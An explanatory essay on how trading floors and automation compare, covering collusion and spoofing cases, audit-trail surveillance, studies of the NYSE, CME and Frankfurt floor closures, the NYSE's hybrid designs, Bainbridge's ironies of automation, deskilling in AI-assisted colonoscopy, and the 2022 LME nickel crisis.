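In the Chicago pits, members could repay favours at customers' expense. FBI agents traded there under false names for about two years before the indictments of 1989, secretly recording conversations. They were investigating suspected breaches of a federal rule that required traders to make futures deals openly and competitively on the floor (Markham, *The Commodity Exchange Monopoly*, 1991). Prosecutors said that brokers and locals had instead arranged some customers' trades between themselves, at prices that left a profit for the local.

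Out-trades gave brokers one motive to collude with locals, because a broker had to cover the loss his mistake caused a customer. According to prosecutors, a local might help cover the loss, and the broker would later repay him with a profitable trade at another customer's expense.

A trader who noticed such a deal had a reason to keep quiet, since he might depend on the same broker for business. Many of the accused pleaded guilty. Juries convicted some of the others, acquitted several, and could not agree about the rest.

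Nasdaq's dealers had no trading floor, but they knew one another and spoke by telephone every day. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as 20⅛ or 20⅜, in 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. If dealers use only even eighths, the spread is at least 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at unchanged quotes would lose at least $250, instead of $125 with a one-eighth spread.

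Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. Dealers in several of the largest stocks, including Intel and Microsoft, began using odd eighths almost at once, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers denied colluding, and some economists thought the habit could have developed without any agreement, though it is hard to see why an innocent habit would end within days of newspaper coverage. Federal investigators later found that dealers had telephoned to complain when colleagues narrowed a spread, and had sometimes refused to trade with those who offered customers a better price in this way. Baker's options traders had also refused to trade with people as a penalty, but for selling in a falling market. The Nasdaq dealers eventually paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

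In the NYSE cases of 2003, regulators accused specialists, who handled customers' orders, of freezing the automatic system, front-running (trading ahead of a customer), and interpositioning (stepping between two customers who could have traded directly). Suppose one customer wants to sell at the market price and another wants to buy. The specialist should match them. If he instead buys from the first at $20.00 and sells to the second at $20.03, he makes three cents a share without providing a service.

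In October 2003 the exchange moved to fine five of its seven specialist firms $150 million for what it called "habitual abuse". Beunza and Millo report that the firms agreed to pay $240 million to settle. Cases against individual specialists were less successful. A jury convicted one specialist of fraud in 2006, but the judge threw out the verdict because prosecutors had not proved that he deceived anyone. An appeals court agreed in 2008 that breaking an exchange rule was not enough to make him guilty of fraud.

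These were members of the exchange where Abolafia had found such respect for the rules. He also described how NYSE specialists in the 1920s helped with "bear raids", in which traders sold heavily to drive a price down and profit from the fall. Those specialists also met the same brokers every day, so daily contact alone cannot have made specialists treat the public fairly. Pressure from regulators probably mattered as well.

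### Audit trails and surveillance software

Traders on an anonymous market cannot shun someone whose name they don't know. Reputation still works away from a floor if people know whom they are dealing with. The investment firm Dimensional Fund Advisors bought large blocks of shares from brokers. According to a business school case that Battalio and colleagues cite, it gave better prices to brokers who told it everything they knew about a stock. Unfamiliar brokers might have to accept a smaller deal or a steeper discount.

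For anonymous trading, exchanges and regulators rely instead on audit trails, which are time-stamped records of orders and trades and who made them. The NYSE already had one for its floor, which recorded each floor broker's badge number but, for electronic orders, only the name of the member firm. After the Chicago prosecutions, a 1992 federal law required futures exchanges to keep more precise records. In 2012, after the Flash Crash, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks orders for shares and options across the whole American market. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring them to report individual investors' names, addresses and birth years, for privacy reasons, so investigators who want to know who is behind an account must ask the broker.

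Surveillance software searches these records for suspicious patterns. To find interpositioning, it can look for cases where a market maker bought from one customer and sold to another at a higher price while both orders were waiting. No customer has to notice or complain, and the search works just as well if every market maker is doing it. A broker standing at the post might have seen the same thing, but to report it he would have had to accuse someone whose help he needed the next day.

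Anonymity also makes some misconduct easier, such as spoofing, the offence Navinder Sarao committed by posting orders he meant to cancel. In a pit, other traders would soon have ignored someone who kept shouting bids and then refusing to honour them. On a screen, they cannot tell a false order from a real one or link it to the same person's previous one.

Congress banned spoofing by name in 2010, and in 2015 Michael Coscia, a high-frequency trader in New Jersey, became the first person criminally convicted of it. He had made about $1.4 million from spoofing in less than three months in 2011. His program placed a small order that he wanted filled and large orders on the opposite side that it quickly cancelled. On CME's markets, about 36 percent of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones. Investigators could see that difference in an audit trail, which the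 traders he was misleading did not have.

Honest market makers cancel most of their orders when prices change, so a pattern of cancelled orders does not prove a crime. Prosecutors also had to show that Coscia intended to cancel his orders when he placed them. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy. Without a witness like this, or messages between traders, intent is much harder to prove.

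Prosecution is also slow. Coscia's conviction came four years after the trading. In 2020 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million over about eight years of spoofing by its traders in metals and US Treasury markets. A specialist who caught a broker lying could start giving him worse prices the same day, without proving anything. The specialist could also punish the wrong person, who had little chance to defend himself.

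Floor members were better than audit trails at catching lies that leave no trace in the order data. A broker who hides bad news and one whose client really needs cash may send identical orders, and the price may fall after either. An audit trail cannot show which broker was honest, but the specialist remembered what each had told him. Audit trails are better when the victim is an outsider, when the loss is a few cents on each of thousands of trades, or when everyone in the group profits from the practice. But someone has to decide what to look for. Nasdaq's price data showed that odd eighths were missing, but this became known only after two professors thought to count them.

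## What happened to markets when floors closed

People on trading floors steadied some prices and caught some mistakes and lies, but they also charged for their services and sometimes cheated. To find out whether customers gained or lost overall, economists have compared prices and trading costs before and after exchanges automated. Broad studies of automation find that it made ordinary trading cheaper. The few studies of markets that lost their floor traders on a known date have mixed results.

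### Cheaper trading on average

Until 2003, clerks at the NYSE's posts typed in each stock's best bid and offer by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced autoquote, software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Six large stocks got it on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others over the next two months, and all the rest on 27 May. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld treated this staggered start as an experiment in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, a 2008 working paper that became a Journal of Finance article in 2011. In March, for example, they could compare stocks that already had autoquote with stocks that did not yet have it, and market-wide news would affect both groups.

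Autoquote mainly helped trading programs, which could now react immediately to a change in the order book. Electronic messages, such as orders and cancellations, rose by about half in the most active stocks. In the largest fifth of stocks, the distance from the midpoint to the best quote narrowed by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or roughly a tenth. The distance from the midpoint to the trade price narrowed by only 0.17 basis points. At the group's average share price of $45.90, that saved someone trading 1,000 shares about 78 cents.

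The new quotes covered fewer shares. Hendershott and colleagues estimate that for every 10 percent by which the spread shrank, the amount on offer shrank by about 4 percent. A large trader might therefore pay more for the last 4 percent of an order. But the spread on that part would have to widen by 240 percent to cancel the saving on the rest, because

0.96 × 10% = 0.04 × 240%

They thought a one-cent widening was much more likely. They found no reliable effect in smaller stocks, perhaps because most of those stocks got autoquote on the last date, leaving few others for comparison.

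The floor stayed fully staffed throughout. Specialists still carried out most trades by hand, and the software replaced only the typing of quotes. This is good evidence that automating a clerical step can lower costs while people remain at the post, but it doesn't test what happens when they are removed.

Jain (2005), in *Financial Market Design and the Equity Premium*, took a much wider view. He collected the dates on which the leading exchanges of 120 countries announced and introduced electronic trading. After the switch, investors accepted a lower equity premium, the extra return they demand for holding shares instead of something safer. The fall was largest in emerging markets. Share prices also rose in the short term, as one would expect. A simple formula for the value of a share is

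price = next year's dividend / (required return − dividend growth)

Suppose a company will pay $1 next year and its dividend grows by 3 percent a year. If investors require a return of 10 percent, the share is worth $14.29. If they require only 9.5 percent, it is worth $15.38, and the company can raise money more cheaply by selling new shares.

Jain controlled for risk and economic conditions. But countries chose when to automate, and some may have made other market reforms in the same years, so automation may not have caused all of the improvement.

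### Why an average can miss a rare failure

Suppose automation saves customers $1 million a day, but about once in ten years it contributes to a crash that costs them $3 billion. Ten years contain about 2,500 trading days, so customers save $2.5 billion and lose $3 billion. The chance that a study covering *n* trading days includes at least one such crash is

1 − (2,499 / 2,500)ⁿ

The autoquote study covered eight months, or about 165 trading days. In about 94 percent of periods that long, researchers would see only the savings and conclude that automation was plainly good for customers.

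Hendershott and colleagues also replaced the most extreme 0.1 percent of values in their data with milder ones. This standard statistical practice keeps a few unusual days from dominating an average, but it makes the results less useful for judging the risk of another crash like that of 6 May 2010.

### The NYSE without its floor

On 23 March 2020, after people at the exchange tested positive for Covid-19, the NYSE closed its trading floor and, for the first time, continued trading electronically without it. It had stopped all trading after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during Hurricane Sandy. The floor reopened on 26 May, after 44 trading days.

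The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) explains that floor brokers could not carry out trades during the closure, while designated market makers (DMMs) kept working from elsewhere. The closure also ended face-to-face contact on the floor. These losses were smaller than they would have been a generation earlier, because the number of floor brokers had fallen from about 2,000 to a few hundred and about 80 percent of trading was already electronic.

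The exchange's own researchers compared the month before the closure with the three and a half weeks after it. They found that spreads widened and that fewer shares were available in the last half-hour of the day. SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*, from a trade group for the securities industry, reports a 53 percent rise in the average spread and links it to the volatility that Covid-19 caused. Because the pandemic was disrupting every market at the time, a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the change came from closing the floor.

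Economists deal with this by using a method called difference-in-differences. They find a control group that went through the same upheaval without the change they are studying, and subtract its change from that of the affected group:

effect = (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)

Nasdaq stocks are a natural control group because Nasdaq had no trading floor to close. Suppose the average spread rose from 5 cents to 9 cents in NYSE stocks and from 6 cents to 9 cents in Nasdaq stocks. Nasdaq spreads rose 3 cents without a floor closing, so the estimated effect of closing the NYSE floor is the remaining 1 cent of the NYSE's 4-cent rise.

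In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) used this method and found that the closure led to wider spreads and larger pricing errors. A pricing error is a short-lived gap between a share's price and an estimate of its underlying value. These errors grew by 2 to 6 percent, according to *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a press release from the University at Buffalo, Roesch's employer. A typical error of 10 cents, for example, would have grown to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents.

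The subtraction works only if NYSE and Nasdaq stocks would have moved alike had the floor stayed open. They may not have in the spring of 2020, because Nasdaq lists many technology companies, while many companies on the NYSE had trouble with their supply chains. All four market-wide halts in March 2020 came before the floor closed on 23 March. If the panic hit NYSE stocks harder than Nasdaq stocks, its easing would have made the closure look less harmful than it was, so this bias cannot explain the harm that Brogaard and colleagues found. Supply-chain trouble that continued into April and May could explain part of it.

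Brogaard and colleagues looked for the cause of the harm by studying two partial reopenings. According to NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021), some floor brokers came back in May 2020 and the market makers in mid-June. The closure had stopped floor brokers from trading and from talking with market makers in person, and the staged return helped separate the two effects. If only the loss of trading had hurt the market, it should have recovered once the brokers were back, but if the loss of conversation had also hurt it, part of the recovery should have waited until June. They conclude that meeting in person helps people pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

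Roesch's second reason in the press release is that clients can let a broker use his own judgement about when and how to trade. That benefit might not need a floor, since a broker at home with a telephone and a screen could do the same if the exchange let him trade from there.

### The closing auction improved

The NYSE ends each day with an auction that sets the official closing price. Funds use this price to value their holdings, and index funds try to trade at it. *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2025) studied how the same closure affected this auction.

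At the time, most investors had to send their auction orders by 3:50 p.m. and could not change them afterwards. Floor brokers could enter, change or cancel orders until ten seconds before 4 p.m., and their orders made up about a third of the auction. The exchange published a running forecast of the closing price from 3:45, but the forecast left out the brokers' orders until 3:55.

This put other investors at a disadvantage. Someone who saw far more buyers than sellers at 3:54 could still send an order to sell, since the exchange accepted late orders from anyone if they reduced an imbalance. A minute later he might learn that brokers had already entered plenty of sell orders. In Hu and Murphy's 2020 working version, which covers S&P 500 stocks from 2011 to 2018, adding the brokers' orders at 3:55 switched the imbalance from buyers to sellers, or from sellers to buyers, in about one auction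 in six.

When the floor closed, the late orders stopped and customers sent ordinary ones earlier. Before the closure, the exchange had typically matched 56 percent of the shares that would trade in the auction by just before 3:55. This rose above 84 percent during the closure and fell back to 55 percent after the floor reopened. The gap between the forecast price at 3:55 and the final price also shrank by more than one percentage point relative to Nasdaq. Most of this improvement disappeared after the floor reopened, so the pandemic is an unlikely cause.

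Another of their measures, the surplus of unmatched orders as a percentage of matched volume, fell by 6 points during the closure but rose by 17 points afterwards. Restoring the floor would account for a rise of about 6 points, so something else must have changed as well.

Part of the jump from 56 to 84 percent follows from the rules, because once nobody could send a late order through a broker, more orders were bound to be in place by 3:55. The figure measures how much outsiders could see, which matters to them, but not whether the closing price was a good one. To judge that, Hu and Murphy looked at the next morning's opening. If an auction pushes a price up only because too many people wanted to buy at that moment, the price should fall back overnight. From 2011 to 2018, about 66 percent of the price move in an NYSE closing auction disappeared by the next opening, compared with 27 percent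 on Nasdaq.

These reversals seemed to weaken while the floor was closed, but in the 2020 version the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The published *Vestigial Tails?* links the stronger reversals at the NYSE to large last-minute imbalances, especially in stocks where brokers' auction fees may have discouraged competition. It concludes that the evidence from the closure supports a causal link.

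The exchange had a financial interest in keeping the late orders, which Hu and Murphy estimate brought in $52 million to $101 million in fees in 2018.

### How one closure could do both

For most of the day, a floor broker competed with everyone else. What he heard from others and the freedom his clients gave him could help him find someone to trade with at a fair price. In the last ten minutes, he also had a privilege that left other investors guessing what he would do. Closing the floor removed both advantages, so ordinary trading could get worse while the closing auction became easier to predict.

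The researchers disagree about the auction itself. Roesch includes "auction quality" among the things that got worse, and one of Hu and Murphy's figures may explain why. During the closure, the gap between the auction price and the last price before it widened by about 4 basis points relative to Nasdaq. If a wide gap is a sign of a bad auction, this suggests that the floor had helped. Hu and Murphy don't draw that conclusion, because a price that moves in the auction and stays there overnight may reflect real news. They also point out that only about half of the widening went away when the floor reopened.

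The closure may also have kept some customers from completing their trades. SIFMA's understanding, in *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means*, was that a market maker on the floor would normally make sure that orders for the close were matched, and that more of these orders went back to customers unfilled during the closure. Hu and Murphy infer the opposite from the smaller imbalances at 3:55, but that was five minutes before the auction ran. A daily count of unfilled closing orders would show which is right.

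An exchange might also struggle to keep the brokers' help while abolishing their privilege. Hu and Murphy suggest that the privilege may partly subsidize market-making firms that also have floor operations and must keep spreads narrow during the day. If they are right, ending it might make some of those firms less willing to stay.

### Losing the market makers

Two exchange outages in 2015 give better evidence of what happens without DMMs than the 2020 closure, when the DMMs kept working. In the week of 6 July 2015, unrelated technical faults stopped trading on two American exchanges at different times, while all the others stayed open. One outage removed the DMMs from the market, while the other removed only firms that had been quoting prices voluntarily.

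*Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) found that liquidity stayed the same when voluntary market makers disappeared, presumably because others took their place. When designated market makers disappeared, however, liquidity fell across the whole market, including on the exchanges that were still working.

The second halt is an imperfect control for the general effect of losing an exchange, because the halt that removed the DMMs also cut off everyone else who traded there, including floor brokers. Still, the result agrees with what Bessembinder and colleagues found when they compared stocks under stricter and looser quoting duties.

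DMMs do most of their trading by algorithm, so this is weak evidence for human traders. They differed from the voluntary firms in having a mild written duty to be present in the market. An exchange could impose that duty on a firm with no one on a floor.

### Chicago's pits after July 2015

When CME closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, floor traders warned that CME's electronic platform, Globex, could not handle some of their work. Traders who want to keep a position in Treasury futures must regularly roll it, replacing the expiring contract with the next one. Some need to trade unequal amounts, such as selling 1,000 of the old contract and buying 1,020 of the new. They could arrange this in the pit, but Globex did not readily offer it. Soybean brokers had a similar complaint about trades that combined soybeans with the products made from them in unusual ratios.

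Gousgounis and Onur, two economists who worked with the futures regulator's records, have studied the closures several times, and their findings changed as their methods improved. *The Effect of Pit Closure on Futures Trading* (2016), a first look at the data without statistical tests, found no definite change in electronic trading costs for most contracts but found two signs of harm. Spreads on lumber futures, which still had substantial pit trading, rose around the time CME announced the closure. Spreads on combined trades in ten-year Treasury notes seemed to rise at the rolling dates after the pits had closed, as the floor traders had warned.

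*The effect of pit closure on futures trading* (Gousgounis and Onur, 2018) reports that electronic trading costs appear to have risen for livestock futures and fallen for Treasury futures. On its own, the livestock result suggests that customers lost something when the pit closed.

Gousgounis and Onur (2024), in *The end of an era*, followed the same livestock customers through both markets and reached a different conclusion. Customers had used the pit for large orders they wanted to complete at once, which cost more wherever they trade. When the pit closed, these orders moved to the screen and raised the average cost there. But across all their orders, in the pit and on the screen, these customers' overall costs fell.

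Invented figures show how both can be true. An earlier draft by the same researchers, Gousgounis and Onur (2017), in *Is Pit Closure Costly for Customers?*, found that customers who used the live cattle pit did about 40 percent of their trading there. Suppose such a customer trades 100 contracts:

| | On the screen | In the pit | Average on the screen | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 60 patient contracts at $5 | 40 urgent contracts at $12 | $5.00 | $7.80 |
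| After the closure | 60 patient contracts at $5 and 40 urgent ones at $10 | None | $7.00 | $7.00 |

The average cost of electronic orders rises by 40 percent, although the customer is better off. A researcher with only the electronic records would report that the customer was harmed. The 2017 draft measured only electronic orders, and it reported that customers' costs had gone up.

Other changes make it hard to tell how closing the pits affected livestock markets. In December 2014, CME stopped using pit trades alone to calculate the daily settlement price, which removed one reason to trade in the pit. Automated trading was also growing, and cattle prices were swinging so much that the Wall Street Journal called the market a "Meat Casino" in 2016. Nobody has done a similar study of all customers' orders in the lumber market, where the first signs of harm appeared.

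The regulator's records also show that customers who had used both the pit and the screen kept trading on the screen. Gousgounis and Onur found no evidence that the locals did, although some stayed active in the options pits. Some locals may have changed their identification codes, which would hide them from the researchers. But if most of them left, the cattle market probably lost much of what they knew about it and about one another.

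### Frankfurt, where the screen closed first

The reverse happened in Germany on 3 November 2003, when the electronic market, Xetra, began closing at 5:30 p.m. instead of 8 p.m. while the Frankfurt trading floor stayed open until 8. Goodfellow and Bohl (2012), in *Forestalling floor closure*, used the change to see who would move to the floor. Many earlier studies had compared different stocks in different countries, so they could not easily separate the floor's effect from other differences. Here the same stocks traded on both Xetra and the floor.

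An earlier version, *The Quality of Floor and Electronic Trading Systems Directly Compared* by Schoene and Bohl, gives figures for 136 stocks. Evening turnover on the floor nearly doubled from October to November, from about €15,400 to €29,700 per stock per quarter-hour. The average evening trade grew from 394 shares to 535. Daytime floor turnover rose only slightly, so a general rise in trading is unlikely to explain the evening increase. The growth was mainly in large stocks, which suggests that the new evening traders were mostly institutions such as investment funds.

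Schoene and Bohl found no sign that these institutions brought private information with them and so made trading riskier for everyone else on the floor. Price swings and estimated spreads on the floor both fell. On Xetra, a larger part of the daytime spread now covered the risk of trading with someone better informed. Schoene and Bohl conclude that investors took their ordinary trades to the floor but used Xetra, where trading was anonymous, for trades based on private information.

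This fits the findings about reputation on the NYSE floor, since a seller who has heard bad news would rather not deal with someone who will remember him. The evidence is indirect, though, because Frankfurt's market makers did not have to publish their order books and the researchers had to estimate the floor's spreads from how prices bounced between trades. The move also does not show that investors preferred the floor, since their main alternative after 5:30 was to wait until morning.

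Schoene and Bohl also cite a 2002 study by Erik Theissen, which found that Frankfurt's electronic market had lower spreads for heavily traded stocks, while the floor did better for those that traded less often. The American evidence is similar. Autoquote's clearest gains came in the largest stocks, and the early signs of harm in Chicago came from lumber and from unusual Treasury trades. A program can easily match buyers with sellers when many people want to trade the same thing, but in a thin market, knowing who might be interested and asking them may help.

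### Checks that leave no trace

All of these studies rely on records of orders, quotes and trades. If a clerk asked a customer whether he really meant eleven million shares, and the customer corrected himself, the records show only an ordinary order. Counting such cases would require other data, such as recordings of telephone calls to the floor or a log of every order that somebody queried. The same gap makes it hard to say how many mistakes people on the floor made and then quietly fixed.

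The NYSE closure was also too short to test the floor's value in a crisis. A failure that happens once in ten years has less than a 2 percent chance of falling within 44 trading days, by the formula above. Brokers and market makers had worked together for years before March 2020 and expected to do so again, and their ties had little time to weaken in between. The effects of a permanent closure might take years to appear, and by then too much else would have changed for a clean comparison.

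| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hendershott and colleagues | NYSE software took over quoting in 2003 | Spreads and the amount on offer |
| Jain | Exchanges in 120 countries introduced electronic trading | The return investors required, share prices and turnover |
| Brogaard and colleagues | The NYSE floor closed in 2020 | Spreads and pricing errors |
| Hu and Murphy | The NYSE floor closed in 2020 | Accuracy of auction forecasts, imbalances and overnight price reversals |
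| Clark-Joseph and colleagues | Faults halted two exchanges in July 2015 | Liquidity across the whole market |
| Gousgounis and Onur | Chicago's livestock futures pits closed in 2015 | Speed and cost of customers' orders |
| Goodfellow and Bohl | Frankfurt's screen closed before its floor from November 2003 | Where investors traded, and signs of private information |
| No study | | Mistaken orders that people stopped before they traded, the floor's value in a rare crisis, and the slow loss of skills and relationships |

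## Keeping people in reserve for emergencies

An exchange might hope to automate routine trading cheaply and keep some people for emergencies, when human judgement is needed. The NYSE has tried two versions of this since 2006. The first nearly put its specialists out of business, and the second gave them a smaller job that they could still do.

### Two designs at the NYSE

The London and Paris stock exchanges replaced their floors with matching engines, but John Thain, the NYSE's chief executive, decided to run an engine and a floor together. Under his Hybrid system, introduced in 2006, the computer could match orders of any size, not only small ones. Specialists could still hold auctions at their posts during the day, so customers could choose between the computer and an auction.

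The specialists could not keep up with the computer, which went on trading a stock while they held an auction in it. One specialist told Beunza and Millo that "the order walks away from you." Hybrid was still too slow for customers who wanted speed, because it took 360 milliseconds to process an order when rival exchanges needed about ten.

Beunza and Millo give these figures:

| Year | NYSE's share of trading in its listed stocks | Specialists' and floor brokers' share of NYSE volume |
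|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 77.9% | 37% |
| 2005 | 76.0% | 29% |
| 2006 | 71.0% | 19% |
| 2007 | 44.3% | 11% (January to June) |
| 2008 | 29.4% | No figure |
| 2009 | 27.2% | 22% |
| 2012 | 23.8% | No figure |

One specialist firm handed back its licence because it thought nobody would pay for it. By early 2008 the exchange had closed three of its five trading rooms. Hybrid was only one cause. Regulation NMS opened the NYSE's stocks to faster rivals at about the same time, and the floor's share of volume had been falling since 1999.

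Duncan Niederauer replaced Thain in December 2007. He spent more than $500 million on automation, but he also brought into the design team former floor members and current members who had introduced new technology on the floor. He appointed one official to represent the specialists' needs and another to represent the brokers'. The team's Next Generation Model, launched in November 2008, limited manual auctions to the opening, the close, special situations and crises. At other times, the new designated market makers traded through algorithms, and the exchange paid them subsidies.

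NYSE officials said that market makers' share of trading more than tripled between 2007 and 2009, to 13 percent, and that floor brokers' share rose similarly, to 6 percent. The total of 19 percent is slightly below the 22 percent in the table. The firms survived, but the recovery is weak evidence that human judgement returned, because trades by a market maker's algorithm count towards the floor's share. When the researchers spent an hour at a market maker's post in 2009, he was watching six screens and no brokers came by.

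Beunza and Millo call the NYSE's approach "blended automation" and draw two principles from it. Duplication means keeping two ways of doing the same job, in this case a matching engine and a staffed floor. Exceptionality means machines do the work unless something unusual happens, so people never have to match a machine's speed. Beunza and Millo compare this to pilots using the autopilot in level flight but taking over for take-off, landing and turbulence. Hybrid had duplication but applied exceptionality only in a crisis, when liquidity replenishment points switched a stock to manual trading.

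Their evidence that the blend makes a market more resilient is the Flash Crash and the autumn of 2008, when the exchange repeatedly switched to manual trading after the bank Lehman Brothers failed. But the newspaper report they cite for the 2008 switches dates from October, the month before the Next Generation Model began. If the switches helped, they did so under Hybrid, which suggests that an emergency pause can be useful even in a design that otherwise works badly.

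### Auctions as practice

The rule that made the NYSE answer orders within a second applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so people could still run the opening and closing auctions. Under Hybrid, these auctions brought in up to 70 percent of specialists' income. They also kept specialists in practice at gathering orders and finding a price, which Beunza and Millo compare to an army training in peacetime. Two auctions a day over about 250 trading days gave specialists some 500 practice runs a year in each stock. But most auctions were calm, so they gave little practice in judging whether a collapsing price made sense.

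Beunza and Millo doubted that the arrangement would last. A short period of manual work each day might maintain an experienced specialist's skills but not be enough to train a successor. Firms that earned more and more from algorithms might also stop investing in their floor staff. According to the Systemic Risk Centre, which published their paper, the number of floor traders at the NYSE fell from about 5,000 in the early 2000s to fewer than 1,000, which leaves fewer experienced people to learn from.

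Another worry was that regulators would introduce pauses for single stocks and so remove the exchange's switch to manual trading. Regulators introduced such pauses after the Flash Crash.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the same difficulty decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers often see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks tend to be the hard ones, and the designers also take away the easy work that kept operators in practice.

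An operator who often brings a plant to a new temperature by hand does it smoothly, with a few small adjustments. One who has spent a year watching a computer do it may overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. He then cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the controls. He normally takes over only when something has already gone wrong, so he is out of practice in a situation that needs more skill than usual.

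The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often. A new operator may never acquire it, since people learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Beunza and Millo raise the same doubt about training successors on a trading floor.

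Having operators watch the computer does not solve the problem. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. At one plant, managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

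Her paper is mostly argument, supported by other people's experiments. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies she described remained.

### Doctors who work with AI

Some recent measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, with an average of almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen.

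In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something other than AI may have caused the drop. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and other changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The review found no other direct evidence that AI had weakened clinicians' unaided skills. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed the same.

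A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss may fade once doctors stop using it.

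In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling regular work with the AI switched off. But the Polish doctors already worked without it often. Their centres switched the AI on and off by date, and 47 percent of the examinations counted after its arrival took place without it. If AI did cause the drop, working without it often was not enough to prevent it.

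Three months is also a short time to forget a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the computer to mark something. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. This habit would matter a great deal in an emergency reserve, because it does the most harm when the computer is wrong.

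### The nickel crisis

In March 2022, staff at the London Metal Exchange (LME) switched off an automatic safeguard during a crisis in the nickel market. The exchange had two kinds of price band, both of which rejected orders outside a set range. A narrow band followed the latest orders and mainly caught typing errors and faulty algorithms. A wide band limited how far the price could move over a longer period, so it would slow rapid price moves even if every order was genuine. The Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the exchange £9.2 million in March 2025, found that in practice the LME treated both kinds as protection against errors.

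Nickel opened at $29,770 a tonne on Monday 7 March and ended the day above $50,000. Traders who had bet on a fall were buying to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. The exchange's clearing house demanded more than $7 billion in extra deposits, and several member firms paid late. That afternoon a committee discussed a limit on the price but decided to wait. The executives told the FCA that they would keep monitoring the market and might suspend trading.

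All of them were in London and off duty overnight. From 1 a.m. London time, a team in Hong Kong, usually of two people, watched the market. Nobody told the team that the committee was worried or that they should phone if the price kept rising. They had asked that Monday whether to consider a trading halt, and colleagues in London had replied that the LME did not use trading halts. The evening handover email explained how London had suspended the bands several times that day to let orders through.

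On 8 March the bands began rejecting orders again, and traders telephoned and emailed to complain. The Hong Kong team widened the narrow band. At 4:49 a.m., with nickel at $60,000, it switched off both bands because the software could not switch off the narrow one alone. By 6:08 the price had reached $101,365. The wide band had been limiting price moves to $6,000 an hour. At that rate nickel could have risen by about $8,000 in those 79 minutes, but it rose by more than $41,000.

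The team emailed reports of the price rises, and then of the suspension, to accounts that nobody was checking at night. It did not phone anyone, because it considered suspending the bands normal practice. One member told the FCA that the price was "decided by the market, decided by the traders, not... us."

A board member who woke at about 5:30 saw the price on his phone and raised the alarm. The exchange stopped nickel trading at 8:15 and later cancelled about $13.4 billion of trades. Its senior managers did not learn until about 9 March that the price bands had been off.

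The exchange replied that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the underlying disorder, according to *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. This is fair, because the main cause was very large private positions that the exchange could not see. But a slower rise would have given people in London more time to respond. When trading resumed, the exchange limited nickel's daily price moves to 15 percent.

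One LME manager told the FCA that the exchange gave its experienced night staff little guidance on when to telephone because it wanted them to use their judgement. But the exchange had never trained them to recognise a disorderly market when all the equipment was working.

### The NYSE opening of January 2023

Keeping a second system in reserve also creates new ways to make mistakes. On 24 January 2023 the NYSE began trading in many stocks without an opening auction. The exchange blamed a manual error in setting up its disaster-recovery system. Its computers treated the opening as a continuation of trading already under way, so the market makers had no auction to run in those stocks and their daily practice could not help. Some share prices jumped or fell sharply, and the exchange cancelled trades in more than 250 securities.

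### What a human reserve needs

People kept for emergencies need practice, information, authority, time and an incentive to act. They need all five at once, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose each is in place on 90 percent of occasions, independently of the others. The chance that all five are in place is then

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59 percent.

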